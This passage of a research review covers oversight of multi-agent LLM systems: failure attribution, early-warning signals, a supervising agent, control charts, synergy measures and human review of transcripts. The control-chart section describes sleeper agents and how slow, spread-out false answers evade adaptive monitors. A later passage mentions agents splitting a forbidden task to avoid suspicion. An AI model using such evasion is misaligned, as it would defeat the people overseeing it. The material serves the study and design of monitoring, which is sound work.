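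*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the kind of fault first, then the agent responsible. A model compares the whole trace with a list of possible faults, such as an agent departing from the task's requirements, and decides whether the trace supports each one, contradicts it or is inconclusive. It names an agent only for supported faults. This suits faults that can be seen only by comparing several agents' work, like the contractor's wrong ticket.

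VerifyMAS and FALAT were both tested on Who&When, but their results can't be compared because Qiao and colleagues didn't score steps for VerifyMAS. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a method finds most of the true faults and most of the faults it reports are true. The best F1 on Who&When for naming an agent and its fault together was 7.4. Adding VerifyMAS to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the F1 for the fault from 11.9 to 13.3 but lowered the F1 for the agent from 55.6 to 43.3.

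Even papers that score steps often use different sets of runs. *ReCast* (2026) leaves out only two of Who&When's 184 runs, which hardly affects its scores. *DeFA* (2026) pools the short runs with the long ones, which has a larger effect. For example, FALAT on the MiniMax 2.5 model scored 46.0% on the short runs and 25.9% on the long ones, or about 40% pooled. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the highest recent figures, 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step. These figures also combine two subsets, so they don't show that the method beats FALAT on long runs.

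Newer models also account for some of the progress. In ReCast's tests, the plain step-by-step method found 17% to 21% of the exact faulty steps on Magentic-One, depending on the model, compared with about 8% for GPT-4o. Rafi and colleagues ran FALAT only on GPT-5.4-Mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax 2.5, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better still.

A score can also be high for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding the run. If the labelled mistake is usually in the last step, a program that always names the last step will do well without reading a word. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes a simple correction,

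*L* = Acc − *A*<sub>pos</sub>,

where Acc is the method's accuracy and *A*<sub>pos</sub> is the accuracy of the best rule that looks only at position, such as always choosing the first, middle or last step. If always choosing the last step scores 40% on some benchmark, a method that scores 46% has a lift of only 6 points.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) raises the same doubt about several benchmarks. In each one, a predictor that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. High scores on such a benchmark are weak evidence that a model can trace an error from one agent to the next, as developers need it to do.

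For now, a developer can reasonably use these methods to decide where to start reading. A system that used them to automatically rewrite or replace an agent after a single failure would often change the wrong one.

### Signs that a run is going nowhere

Attribution begins after a failure, when the system has already spent its time and money. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, studied signals that a program can compute while the agents are still working. Their system had an orchestrator, a search agent, and an execution agent that worked on files and ran calculations. It attempted 165 GAIA questions, with at most eight orchestrator steps and eight tool calls per question and a soft limit of 25,000 tokens.

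To detect repetition, the program reduces each action to a standard signature and compares it with earlier ones. It warns if the same signature keeps returning or if two signatures alternate. To detect a lack of new information, it counts items such as new web addresses and newly extracted facts, and warns after several steps that add little. It tracks tokens and tool calls against their limits and notes when the agents keep using them but find little new information. It also warns when a tool fails several times in a row.

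One run shows why error messages are not enough. The orchestrator twice asked for information about the indentation of a poem by Audre Lorde. It had the search agent open a page on the Poetry Foundation's website twice, open a page on another site twice, and then return to the first. Every call succeeded, so a count of tool errors would have been zero, but the run used 11,749 tokens and ended in a loop.

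Of the 165 runs, 98 ended with an answer that the orchestrator marked as usable, and 67 did not. The program gave at least one warning in 56 of the 67 failed runs and none in the other 11. On average, the failed runs with a warning used 58% of their tokens after the first warning, computation that an early intervention might have saved.

But about one in three of the runs that the program warned about, 27 in all, still ended with a usable answer. In one of these, the execution agent failed three times in a row on a question about American ice-cream standards, yet the evidence in the trace supported the final answer well. Li and colleagues therefore treat a warning as an opportunity to intervene rather than a rule for stopping the run automatically.

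About a third of warned runs still produce a usable answer, so by a rough calculation, stopping is better only if such an answer is worth less than about three times the tokens needed to finish the run. The average run here used between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, depending on difficulty, so finishing a warned run took a few thousand more, and most users would probably rather wait for the answer. Stopping could make more sense for a system that runs for days.

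These signals are much worse at detecting wrong answers. A model compared 30 of the usable answers, ten from each of GAIA's three difficulty levels, with the reference answers and judged 12 correct. If the share of wrong answers at each level held for all 98 usable answers, about 55 were wrong. At least 28 of those would have come from runs without a warning, since only 27 usable runs had one. In one run without any tool errors, the agents returned a clean answer that had almost no support in the pages they had opened.

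Li and colleagues also tried gentler responses on ten questions of medium difficulty. After a loop warning, the system had to vary its search, and after a warning about missing evidence, it had to open a source. Eight runs gave usable answers. The share of tokens spent after the first warning was 30%, compared with 64% in the earlier runs at that level, but the 30% comes from a single failed run, so it doesn't yet show that the responses saved tokens.

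### SupervisorAgent: when to look and what to do

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, tested a wider range of responses. They added a supervising model, SupervisorAgent, to existing teams of agents. Having it read every step would have cost too much, so a simple program without a language model decides which steps it sees. The program checks for four conditions in order and acts on the first that applies. The settings on GAIA were as follows.

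| What the program detects | What the supervisor may do |
|---|---|
| A final report from a subagent | Condense the report |
| An error message | Guide the agent, correct the observation or verify a fact |
| Every eighth step, or five identical tool calls in a row | Approve or guide |
| A tool result of more than 3,000 characters | Replace it with a shorter version |

If none of these applies, the step goes ahead without review.

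When the program selects a step, the supervisor receives the agent's name, the user's overall task, the agent's own part of that task, a record of the agent's recent actions and a summary of the latest step. When it is checking for inefficiency, it also receives a record of what all the agents have done, because one agent's transcript may not show that another has already tried the same search.

The four responses differ in how much they change:

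- Approving leaves the run alone. An agent that opens page after page may be working through a long document, which is slow but necessary.
- Guiding adds a hint to what the agent has just read, for example to search by date. The original text remains.
- Correcting an observation replaces the text with the supervisor's version, so the agent no longer sees the original.
- Verifying sends a question to another agent, which checks it with outside sources and adds what it finds.

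Lin and colleagues tell the supervisor that it must intervene after an error message rather than simply approve, although the program ignores some known tool failures that the agent can handle itself. They allow at most two hints about inefficiency for each part of the task, to keep the supervisor from getting into a loop of its own.

They tested Smolagent, an open-source agent framework, with and without SupervisorAgent on GAIA, using GPT-4.1. The token counts below include the tokens SupervisorAgent used, and the numbers of correct answers are calculated from the published percentages.

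| GAIA level | Questions | Correct without supervisor | Correct with supervisor | Tokens per question without | Tokens per question with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 33 | 33 | 299,000 | 258,000 | 13% |
| 2 | 86 | 46 | 44 | 620,000 | 405,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 26 | 5 | 7 | 691,000 | 489,000 | 29% |
| All | 165 | 84 | 84 | 528,000 | 371,000 | 30% |

At Level 2, the supervised system used 35% fewer tokens and answered two fewer questions correctly. It answered two more correctly at Level 3, so the total stayed the same. Differences of two questions could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that the supervisor saved tokens on this system, but not that it made the answers better or worse. The supervisor also increased the average time per question from 234 to 321 seconds.

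The supervisor saved the most by shortening text. Without that function, the overall saving fell from 30% to 16%. The system answered 79 questions correctly without the function for handling errors and 80 without the hints about inefficiency, instead of 84. This suggests that those two functions protect accuracy, but again the differences are small.

The size of the token saving also depends on the system being supervised. Smolagent used unusually many tokens, at 528,000 per question, and answered 51% of the questions correctly. AWorld, another framework in the same tests, answered 60% correctly with 128,000 tokens per question. Lin and colleagues also tried their supervisor with AWorld on 30 questions chosen for their high token use. AWorld used 155,000 tokens per question alone, 224,000 with the supervisor, and 354,000 with its own checking agent. It answered seven questions correctly alone,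 11 with the supervisor, and nine with the checking agent. For a system that wastes fewer tokens, supervision may improve accuracy but increase token use.

### Steps the supervisor never sees

The step-by-step account of one GAIA question shows how hard it is to tell whether an intervention led to a correct answer. The question includes a photograph of dogs in harnesses and asks which meat appears in a story that the harness maker published on 8 December 2022. Without the supervisor, the agents settled on the brand RC Pets, paged through its blog, tried archived copies and social media, and gave up. With the supervisor, an agent was already paging through the blog of another brand, Ruffwear, when the supervisor advised it to search for the date. The agents then found the story, which mentions bacon.

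Lin and colleagues attribute the unsupervised failure to the paging. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error was probably the choice of brand, since no search of RC Pets' pages could have found a Ruffwear story. The supervisor doesn't correct the brand in the published log, so the second run may have succeeded because it began with the right one. The supervisor's advice probably saved many steps, but one pair of runs isn't enough to establish that it led to the correct answer.

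The filter can easily let a wrong brand through, because the mistake produces no error message, takes few words and needn't lead to repetition until later. It could also let through the wrong revenue in the margin example. If the search agent passed on "$2 million" in a short message at step 2, none of the four conditions would apply. If the agent sent a final report, the supervisor would receive it with instructions to condense it. The supervisor might detect that the figure was for 2014, or it might leave out the year and make the mistake harder to find.

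The supervisor receives enough information to catch some of these mistakes. In the travel run, it would have had both the contractor's request and the booking agent's actions, while none of the three reviewers had both. But the booking produced no errors, no loop and little text, so the supervisor would probably have had no reason to check it unless the booking agent's message counted as a final report.

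The regular check at every eighth step reduces this problem, since it doesn't depend on anything looking wrong. A mistake at step 3 could still spread for five steps before the check. By then another agent may have built on it, and the supervisor, which checks for inefficiency, may see only agents working efficiently. Checking more often would shorten the delay but reduce the savings.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may trigger the filter too rarely, because they make fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones. They suggest a filter that learns from experience. It would need examples of subtle mistakes labeled with where they began, and the work on Who&When shows that such labels take a lot of work to produce and are uncertain.

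The supervisor can also introduce mistakes. In tests with another framework, single tool results sometimes exceeded 200,000 characters, and Lin and colleagues warn that the supervisor may omit or invent details when condensing results that long. They also found that apparent clutter in web pages, such as formatting code and signs that the text continued, sometimes helped the agents decide what to do next. If the supervisor removes a detail that the next agent needed, the supervisor has made the decisive error, but a developer will see only that the next agent missed the detail unless the trace keeps the original text next to the replacement.

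## Statistical alarms for a whole population of agents

Lin and colleagues hand-picked their supervisor's thresholds, such as five identical calls in a row. That works for one team, but an operator with 1,000 agents doing different jobs can't pick a sensible limit for each. The alternative, which factories have used for about a century, is to record what is normal and have a program raise an alarm when a reading departs from it.

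### The control chart

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to separate ordinary variation in manufacturing from variation with a cause worth finding. The chart plots one measurement over time. A centre line marks the measurement's average when the process is working normally, with a control limit on either side, usually three standard deviations away. The standard deviation measures how far readings typically fall from their average. A reading outside the limits triggers an alarm.

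An agent might make 40 tool calls an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Limits set three standard deviations from the average would be 25 and 55, so 58 calls in an hour would set off an alarm and 52 would not. An operator couldn't tell from the alarm alone whether the agent is stuck in a loop or has a harder job than usual.

If readings follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, 0.27% of them fall more than three standard deviations from the average by chance, according to *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST. Alarm limits set at that distance give one false alarm in about 370 readings, which is tolerable for one machine. But 1,000 agents, each with its own chart, would produce 2.7 false alarms per time step, or about 65 a day if the readings are hourly. Limits at four standard deviations would reduce this to about one false alarm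 every 16 hours. However, if an agent's average rose by three standard deviations, each reading would have only a 16% chance of setting off an alarm, compared with 50% under the three-deviation limits.

Many measurements of agents are counts of rare events, which don't follow a bell curve. NIST gives the example of an event that happens 0.8 times per period on average. The upper limit is 3.48, so four or more events set off an alarm, and this happens by chance in 0.9% of periods. If each agent's tool errors followed the same pattern, 1,000 agents would produce about nine false alarms per period.

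Shewhart chose three standard deviations for an economic reason. Wheeler explains in *Why Three-Sigma Limits?* that he wanted limits beyond which looking for a cause was worthwhile. By that standard, the right limit for an agent depends on the cost of an investigation, the harm a missed problem could do and how rare real problems are. An operator might accept many false alarms from an agent that can move money but very few from one that sorts photographs.

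Something can be wrong even when every reading is inside the limits. For example, if 25 readings in a row fall above the centre line and the next five fall below it, something has probably changed. A count can also stay within its limits while the incidents it covers become more serious.

### One number for a group

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, replace the separate charts with one chart for the whole group. They treat the agents as black boxes and use only their answers to a set of questions. A program calculates the group's reading in four stages:

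1. At each time step it asks every agent the same questions and turns each answer into a list of numbers, as Clio does with topics.
2. It measures how much any two agents' answers differ, and how much each agent's answers differ from one time to another.
3. It places every agent at every time step on a line, so that the distances between them match these differences as closely as possible.
4. It compares the group's whole arrangement at each time step with its arrangement at every other step, and places the steps themselves on a second line. A step's position on this line is the group's reading.

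Two steps have similar readings if the group gave similar answers at both. A change in the reading therefore shows that the group has changed, but not whether it has improved. The reading also depends on which questions are asked, so it stays the same if the agents change their behaviour in a way that doesn't affect any of the answers.

Helm and colleagues tested the chart on a simulated group of five agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10, like "What is the weather today?", had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent began with a different fifth of the answers in its memory. At every step, each agent picked another at random, asked it five questions and stored what it learned. Agents that favoured recent memories kept up with the changing answers fairly well. Without that preference, accuracy on the changing questions fell to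 about 20%, no better than chance, so the group had to keep changing to stay accurate.

### Fixed and adaptive baselines

Helm and colleagues first used a fixed baseline, with the average and spread calculated from steps 100 to 300 and never updated. As the agents learned, the group's reading drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated false alarms. The researchers then tried an adaptive baseline, which recalculates the average and spread from the previous 200 steps. Its limits moved with the group, and the reading mostly stayed between them.

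Next they added a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a chosen moment and then turns against the group. From step 400 it answered some questions with a fixed phrase instead of the right answer, and the share of such answers rose to 75%.

| Time to reach 75% | Adaptive chart | Accuracy of the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | Several alarms in a row | Fell sharply, then partly recovered |
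| 800 steps | Mostly within the limits | Fell slowly and settled at a lower level |

The slow attack did more lasting damage but caused less alarm. To measure how often this happens, Helm and colleagues ran each kind of attack 100 times, using a simple program in place of the language model to save money. An attack that built up over 800 steps set off fewer alarms than one that built up over 100, whether the alarm limits were set at two, three or five standard deviations. At five standard deviations, the 800-step attack looked almost the same as no attack.

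Suppose a reading rises by 0.1 standard deviations per step, ignoring random variation. With a fixed baseline, the reading reaches the three-deviation line at step 30. Now suppose the baseline moves a tenth of the way towards each new reading. If the reading is *g* standard deviations above the baseline, the baseline rises by 0.1*g*. The gap stops growing when the baseline rises as fast as the reading, so 0.1*g* = 0.1 and *g* = 1. After 100 steps the reading is 10 standard deviations above where it began but only about 1 above the baseline, which is too little to reach the three-deviation line.

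Random variation makes this drift easier to notice. Readings centred one standard deviation above the baseline cross a limit about 2.3% of the time instead of 0.27%, so a supervisor who counted alarms would see them rise about eightfold. But if the drift were ten times slower, the gap would settle at 0.1 standard deviations and the alarm rate would be 0.28%, practically indistinguishable from normal. The fixed line would still detect that drift at about step 300.

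The 200-step window also hides a drift in a second way, because it recalculates the spread as well as the average. Once a drift of 0.1 standard deviations per step has filled the window, the reading is about 10 standard deviations above the window's average. But the drift has also widened the window's spread to almost six times its normal size, so the upper limit is nearly 18 standard deviations above the average. Once a steady drift fills the window, it can't push the reading past such limits by itself, however fast it is. An alarm is most likely near the start, while most of the readings in the window are from before the drift.

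The window also adjusts to sudden changes. If the reading jumps and stays at its new level, the chart can raise extra alarms for at most 200 steps. After that, every reading in the window comes from after the jump, so the alarms return to their normal rate. A supervisor who was slow to investigate might think the problem had gone away.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

Helm and colleagues prove that this weakness extends beyond their simulation. Under certain assumptions, and with enough sleeper agents, some schedule of false answers can move the group's reading by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the chance of an alarm as close to normal as the attacker likes. The proof keeps the total number of false answers the same and spreads them over more time. For example, 1,000 false answers amount to five per step over 200 steps but only one every 20 steps over 20,000 steps, so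 the change within any window becomes very small.

Two of the assumptions are strong. One is that normal readings are independent, which Helm and colleagues admit isn't true even in their own simulation. The other is that the effect of the attack depends on the number of false answers and doesn't fade over time. If honest agents corrected one another, they might undo a slow attacker's effect as quickly as it built up. The partial recovery after the fast attack suggests that some correction happens.

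They also prove that a fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, since a legitimate change larger than the limits sets off almost constant alarms. More broadly, they conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every attacker. They expect this to hold even for monitors that can read agents' reasoning and tool calls, but call that an open question.

In their simulation, a supervisor who knew the 40 permanent answers might soften the trade-off by grading the agents on those questions and comparing the scores with a fixed baseline, because honest learning would never make a correct permanent answer wrong. This wouldn't refute the conjecture, because an attacker could still lie about things the supervisor can't check, but the attacker would have less to lie about. Helm and colleagues suggest adding a second kind of chart, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations instead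 of testing each reading alone. An attacker can also evade a CUSUM chart whose baseline adapts, but a schedule that evades one chart may not evade the other.

They also simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents, again without a language model. In one set of runs, 100 sleeper agents, or 0.1% of the population, got their phrase into the memories of 57% of the other agents. That 57% includes every agent that stored the phrase, whether or not it repeated it. The chart raised alarms 35% less often than in matching runs without sleepers.

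The phrase spread much further when agents had more contacts. With ten sleepers among 10,000 agents, it reached 10% of the others when each agent had about nine contacts and 58% when each had about 1,000. Limiting contacts, which reduces coupling, is therefore a defence that doesn't depend on noticing the attack.

The chart did raise more alarms in some of the large simulations. With only 50 questions, a single sleeper reached every other agent, and in networks of 1,000 agents or more the alarm rate was 1.4 to 1.8 times that of the clean runs. Researchers can detect such a rise by comparing two sets of simulations, but a supervisor has only one live system and no clean copy to compare it with.

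No one has shown that the method works live, either. The program calculates each step's position from the whole record, including later steps. A live version would need fixed coordinates from a reference period, and an attacker already active during that period could distort them.

### Two bits and their parity

A chart of the group's answers compares what the agents say at different times, but some joint behaviour, like the mistake in the travel run, appears only when someone compares several agents' records. The simplest example uses two random bits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their parity, P, is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

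| A | B | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who learns that A is 1 still has no idea what P is, because B could be either value. Learning B alone is just as useless, but A and B together fix P completely. Information theory expresses this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *H* is uncertainty in bits,

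*I*(A; P) = *H*(P) − *H*(P | A) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The result for B is the same, while *I*(A, B; P) = 1 − 0 = 1.

The same thing could happen with two agents that check invoices. Suppose that each approves half of them at random, and that a faulty program pays only the invoices that exactly one agent approves. Each agent's approval rate stays at 50%, so a control chart for either one is flat. Half of the invoices that an agent approves get paid, and so do half of those it rejects, so each agent's decisions appear unrelated to the payments. To find the fault, someone has to compare both agents' decisions on each invoice with whether it was paid.

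Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources carry about a target into redundant information, which either source provides, unique information, which only one provides, and synergistic information, which they provide only together:

*I*(X₁, X₂; Y) = Redundant + Unique₁ + Unique₂ + Synergistic.

For the parity example, this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1.

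The division isn't always so clear. A researcher can measure the information in the first source, in the second and in both, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. The researcher has to choose a definition for one of the unknowns, and different definitions give different results. Suppose P were 1 only when both bits were 1. The two bits together would then carry 0.81 bits of information about P. Synergy would be 0.50 bits of that under one common definition and 0.31 under another method that Riedl and Rosas describe. A published synergy score therefore means little unless readers know which definition was used.

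### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used these ideas to test whether groups of language models coordinate. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't see each other's guesses and don't know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

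The game is hard because identical agents usually can't win. If the target is 237 and all ten agents guess 23, the total is 230, which is too low. If they all then guess 24, the total is 240, which is too high, and the group can alternate between these guesses forever. The group wins if, for example, three agents guess 23 and seven guess 24.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

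- In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice on how to search.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music.
- In the theory-of-mind condition, each agent had a character and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

One test measured synergy in pairs of agents, meaning how much two agents' current guesses together reveal about their next guesses that neither guess reveals alone. Another looked at the whole group:

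*S* = *I*(*V*<sub>now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>) − Σ *I*(*X*<sub>k,now</sub>; *V*<sub>next</sub>),

where *V* is the group's error and *X*<sub>k</sub> is agent *k*'s guess. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up. Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled copies of the same data, in which the links between agents, or between rounds, no longer existed.

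Results pooled over many groups showed signs of synergy in all three conditions, but the kind of coordination differed. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind condition. They predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, so the coordination seems to have consisted mainly of agents aligning with the group's feedback in similar ways. Agents in this condition also differed most consistently from one another, with some regularly guessing higher than others.

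Better coordination didn't clearly lead to more wins, since the three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but a group with more of both was more likely to win. Riedl attributes this to a group's need for a common aim as well as different roles. That is plausible, but this game rewards exactly that combination, and Riedl tested no other task.

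The pair test also found synergy in groups that mostly lost. With Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, no condition had a success rate above 14%, yet the pooled result was highly significant. A high synergy score therefore doesn't mean that a group is doing its job well.

### How much data the test needs

Riedl's pooled results come from hundreds of groups, but a supervisor usually has only one system. At a threshold where chance alone would flag 5% of groups, the whole-group test flagged about 3.5%, so it was useless for judging any one group. The pair test did better, flagging about 32%. A longer record from one system could make up for having only one group, but the agents may change while the record grows, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

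Riedl reduced every guess to "high" or "low" so that the analysis could work with short games. A pair of agents then has four possible combinations of guesses in each round, and so 16 possible transitions from one round to the next. A game of 20 rounds provides only 19 observations of these transitions. With so few, chance patterns look like coordination. By a standard approximation, the current guesses of two unrelated agents would appear to carry about a third of a bit of information about their next guesses. With 1,000 observations, this false signal would be less than a hundredth of a bit. Comparing the results with shuffled data removes much of this error, but not all of it.

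The results also depended on the comparison. When Riedl used three levels instead of two, the pair test found synergy in the plain and persona conditions but not in the theory-of-mind condition. With a stricter correction for what agents would do if they followed the feedback independently, only the theory-of-mind condition showed synergy. Riedl reasonably considers the stricter version more informative, but two supervisors who each ran a different version would have reached opposite conclusions.

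Larger systems make the problem worse. With 1,000 agents, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 25,000 of the 499,500 pairs by chance. Testing pairs also misses effects that appear only in larger combinations. If P were the parity of three random bits, knowing any two of them would not help predict it. A full decomposition would detect such effects, but Riedl and Rosas describe it as intractable for six or more variables.

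The whole-group test avoids that limit but can give a very low score to agents that act in lockstep. Suppose ten agents always make the same guess, and each guess carries one bit of information about the group's next error. If the group's current error also carries one bit, the score is 1 − 10 = −9, because the test subtracts the same information ten times. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat negative scores as inconclusive. A supervisor worried about agents copying one another would need to measure redundancy separately.

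### Whether the coordination is harmful

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, cites Riedl's work in its request for tools to detect "undesirable or unanticipated coordination". It points out that collusion and cascading failures are population-level problems that oversight of individual agents may miss. But Riedl's experiment didn't test whether the measure can identify harmful coordination, since the agents were supposed to coordinate. Agents that divide up a search to avoid duplicating work could get the same score as agents that divide up a forbidden task so that no single part looks suspicious.

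A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents influenced each other. Riedl and Rosas warn that shared cues can produce apparent synergy, for example if two agents react differently to the same news. Riedl assigned the instructions at random, so he could conclude that they changed the groups' behaviour. A supervisor who only watches a live system can't draw that kind of conclusion.

The measure is more useful when the supervisor chooses the target carefully, because synergy about whether money leaves an account without approval is much more worrying than synergy about two agents' next moves. The supervisor can also compare the results with the system's design, since strong synergy between two agents that have no task in common needs explaining. Both approaches require someone to decide beforehand which outcomes or connections matter. Otherwise, a reviewer can mainly use a high score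 to choose which agents' transcripts to read side by side.

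## What people catch when they review agents' work

After a signal leads a reviewer to a transcript, the reviewer still has to notice what is wrong with it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft assistant that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. One part of its screen lists the agent's plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions. Another shows the live browser and saved screenshots. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent needs their approval for actions it can't undo.

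All the participants worked for a large technology company and had experience with AI agents, so they may have been better at reviewing agents' work than most users.

### Errors in the full display

Twelve people who had never used Magentic-UI tried it for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
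| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Just over half of the attempts produced a wrong result, even though a person supervised each one. In a failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but only two had been added to the cart.

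The aquarium task asked about four visits by two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got to the right answer. If the two-year-old enters free, the saving is

4(2*a* + *c*) − *m*,

where *a* and *c* are the adult and child ticket prices and *m* is the cost of the passes. An estimate of *c* that is $10 too high adds $40 to the saving, and the result still looks like a reasonable sum of money.

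The agent also made choices that could only be judged by asking the family. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. The aquarium charges Washington State residents less, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. The agent consistently made the opposite assumption on the website of a children's museum in the same city. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site has a box for residents to tick, so the agent seems to have done whatever was easiest on each site.

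Participants found the long display repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the details only if the answer seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. This study didn't compare the display with any other, so it couldn't show how many of the errors a shorter one would have exposed.

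### Three shorter displays

The researchers then designed three kinds of summary and asked twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, to judge finished answers. One was a flowchart with a box for each main action and arrows for the order. Another, the citation summary, was a short text explaining the answer, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third, the specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could also always open the full display.

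Each summary came with its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered wrongly. Participants could say that an answer was right or wrong, or that they had too little information. For some questions, the researchers accepted "too little information" as correct.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
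| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent looked up reviews of six hiking trails, a sensible step, without showing that it misread one of the reviews.

Leaving out the agent's process also caused problems. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the question required. People using the specification sometimes lost track of what the agent had done. They went back to the full display eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citation summary.

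The percentages are weak evidence that one summary is better than another. Each figure for wrong answers comes from 23 verdicts, so the 26-point gap between the flowchart and the specification has a margin of error of about 28 points. The questions also differed, and the flowchart may have been tested on harder ones. The participants' explanations are better evidence because they show how a person can look at an accurate account of the steps and still approve a wrong result.

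### Requirements, assumptions and confidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues placed the requirements and assumptions beside the full display and linked each one to highlighted text and screenshots. A green tick meant the answer met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant this was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely, had about five minutes per answer, and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7.

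Reviewers judged 73% of answers correctly with the original display and 77% with the new one. The researchers published averages rather than counts, but only one set of counts matches those averages.

| Answer and verdict | Verdicts, original | Verdicts, new | Confidence, original | Confidence, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rejected | 13 | 13 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 11 | 11 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
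| Right answer, accepted | 22 | 24 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Right answer, rejected | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | None |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

They did work faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the original. Across all answers, the average fell by only 5%, from 233 seconds to 221, so a reviewer could judge about 16 answers an hour instead of 15. That would help if some answers would otherwise go unread, but a reviewer with a fixed number of answers would miss just as many errors and finish slightly earlier.

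The change in confidence could do more harm. Confidence is useful if it is lower when the reviewer is wrong, because it then shows which answers need a second look. With the original display, people were much less sure (by 1.4 points) of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. Rechecking the approvals people were least sure of would probably have caught some of the missed errors under the original display, but would have been little use under the new one.

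The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. An automatic version could easily make the same mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent systems, argues that verification should compare the observed state of the world with the user's goal rather than just ask the same model whether it believes it succeeded. For the pizza order, that would have meant counting the items in the cart.

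Another possible reason is that participants checked what was easy to check. They often confirmed the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, but missed an error elsewhere. Seeing several correct details can make an answer feel verified even if none of them is related to the mistake. The evidence on the screen also came from places the agent had chosen to look. On at least one task, every participant thought the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough, but they couldn't tell from its screenshots what it had overlooked.

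With only 12 participants, none of these effects is certain. The 95% confidence interval for faster error finding includes zero, and the interval for accuracy ranges from a moderate loss to a large gain. Only the interval for higher confidence in wrong answers that people accepted excludes zero, and only barely (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations). This was one of nine such comparisons, so the result could be due to chance. Participants could also redo a task in the browser, which may have made the difference between the interfaces smaller than it would be in everyday use.

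Listing the agent's assumptions still seems worthwhile. In the travel example, the contractor would have known exactly what was wrong after reading "the traveller is an executive leaving from head office". But the list is hard to produce. People wrote it in this study, whereas a working product would need a program that could identify which of an agent's many guesses affected the result.

### DiLLS and runs that have already failed

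A developer who knows that a run failed still has to find out why. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems and found that they struggled to get an overview from raw logs. Some rebuilt the system's plan in their own notes, and some had to infer whether the agents had followed it.

The researchers' tool, DiLLS, presents a run in three layers. They took the layers from activity theory, a psychological account of human work that divides an activity into actions with goals and those actions into routine operations.

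- The activity layer is a table of the system's plans. It shows which agents worked on each action, whether the action succeeded, failed or never started, and why the system replaced one plan with another.
- The action layer lists the operations within an action, with a short description of each result.
- The operation layer contains the original logs.

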